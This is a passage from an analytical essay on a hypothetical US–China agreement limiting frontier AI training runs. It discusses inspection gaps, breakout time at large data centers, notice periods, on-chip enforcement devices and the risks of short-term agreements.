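If American computing keeps growing faster than China's, Chinese inspectors would lose more from an interruption than American inspectors would. If inspections stopped for a year while American computing power grew 2.6-fold and China's grew 1.5-fold, at least 62 percent of American computing power would be new to Chinese inspectors when they returned, while 33 percent of China's would be new to American inspectors. This gives Beijing a reason to protect the inspections, although it has not usually considered such losses when deciding how to protest over Taiwan.

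### Breakout time and notice periods

How much these gaps matter depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that stops complying would need to get what the agreement forbids. The term became widely known through the Iran deal. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from the two or three months they estimated before the deal. A year would give other governments time to detect the attempt and respond.

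In the hypothetical agreement, breakout means training a model above the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and chips in a training run might average half their rated speed. The time needed is then

breakout time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 5 × 10¹⁴)

The Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could reach the limit in about 17 days. Huawei's Horinger site would need 143 days. These times assume that the owner has already written the software and prepared the data, and that the whole site can work on one model, which Huawei's engineers might find hard to achieve.

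Leading developers usually plan longer runs because they want to train the largest model they can. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models, the most capable of their day, had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimated that extending runs beyond about nine months would not be worthwhile, and that the trend would reach that length around May 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months.

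New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, and Open Skies required six. With similar notice periods, a government that kept to the agreement until its notice expired and then began a frontier run would give its rival ten to fourteen months of warning, close to the Iran deal's target. But if it began training on the day it gave notice, it could exceed the limit at New Carlisle more than two months before even a three-month notice period ended. If it suspended the agreement instead of withdrawing, or stopped answering requests for visits, it might give no notice.

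Breakout time would also keep shrinking while both sides complied. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows about 3.3 times a year. In its analysis of training length, Epoch AI also estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together, these trends would shorten a breakout time of one year to about five weeks after a year. The Iran deal kept breakout time from shrinking by capping centrifuges and uranium, but the hypothetical agreement has no cap on chips.

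*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by breakout time because they can calculate it from a state's uranium and enrichment plants. But nobody has a mature science for predicting what an AI model will be able to do, and the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood. A model trained below the limit might still have the ability that the two governments feared. The 17 days therefore measure how soon a country could break a rule, which may differ from how soon it could become dangerous.

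### How data centers differ from missile bases

A missile usually belongs to a state, but the chips in a data center may belong to one company and be used by another. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. Inspectors might need the owner's help to count the chips and the user's records to learn what the chips are being used for, so either company could delay an inspection even if both governments wanted it. A suspicious Chinese government could then mistake a contract dispute between two American companies for obstruction by the US government.

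AI companies also have reason to dislike inspections, because a competitor who copied a model would have the finished product, whereas a rival who photographs a missile still has to build one. The chemical industry accepted inspections partly because of managed access, but its inspectors rarely had to get near a company's most valuable possession. AI companies that feared their models would be copied would probably lobby to narrow the inspections, and the government would be more receptive during a dispute with China.

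Large data centers are easier to watch than most weapons. Epoch AI based its estimates for Horinger on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures, and figures on chip supply and efficiency. If a private research group can do this for a data center in Inner Mongolia, intelligence agencies can probably do better. A government may therefore still know about chips that nobody has inspected, and the percentages in the table overstate how much a government with good satellites would lose. The estimates would get worse if companies stopped publishing figures, and they would be of little use for computing spread over many smaller buildings. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training runs across more clusters in response to the limit on training time.

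Devices that work without visiting inspectors may be the most important difference. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose a secure processor that would monitor the data entering and leaving each chip and block computations that broke the agreed rules. It would check compliance inside the data center, so it would not have to send the owner's secrets abroad. If someone tampered with the processor, the chip would stop working. An agreed number of the parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

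Such a device could keep enforcing the rules after the inspectors left. A government that left New START could stop opening its bases, but one that left this arrangement would also have to remove the devices from its chips without destroying the chips. Rapid growth in computing power would help to spread the devices. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, chips made in the next two years would supply about 85 percent of the total at the end of that period, so fitting the devices only to new chips would cover most computing power by then.

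Ammann helped to design the proposed device and believes that it is technically feasible. But no government has relied on one, and a state that held the chips and had years to study them might find a way around it. China could also start making chips without the device as soon as it left the agreement. A more immediate obstacle is that a chip that disables itself looks much like the kill switch that Chinese officials suspected in Nvidia's H20. Those officials would be unlikely to accept the device unless both countries could build and test it. The two governments would also have to agree on what would happen to the approval rule if one of them withdrew.

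### Whether one or two years would be enough

All this assumes that an AI agreement should last, which is debatable. AI is changing so quickly that rules written in 2027 may make little sense in 2030. A one- or two-year pause in larger training runs could give developers time to improve their safeguards and let both governments learn how to inspect a data center. Even one complete round of visits would give each side a better starting point for the next agreement.

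The main objection to a short agreement is that its end could start a race. If installed computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it would rise almost sevenfold over two years while the training limit stayed the same. Once the limit lapsed, companies in both countries could immediately begin much larger training runs, and each government would have reason to fear that the other had prepared first.

A known end date also weakens the agreement before that date arrives. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refrains from cheating partly because it would lose the deal's future gains. On the last day no future gains remain, so only the cost of the attempt discourages cheating. Both sides can foresee this, which gives them a reason to start preparing earlier. The effect is smaller if they expect to renew the agreement, but by then they may be in a quarrel that makes renewal doubtful.

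The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 supports both views. When the Soviet Union ended it in 1961, the United States resumed testing within weeks. In 1962 the two countries carried out more nuclear tests than in any other year. But a year later they signed the partial test ban, which drew on negotiations held during the moratorium.

New START's limits held for almost six years without inspections, but neither side had much to gain from exceeding them. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to exceed a training limit as soon as it expired. A short agreement is still probably better than none if the parties use the time to build something that can outlast it, such as a tested chip registry, and keep exchanging chip counts after the training limit ends. They could also raise the limit in steps to avoid a sudden jump on the last day, although each step would allow some of the training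 the agreement was meant to delay.
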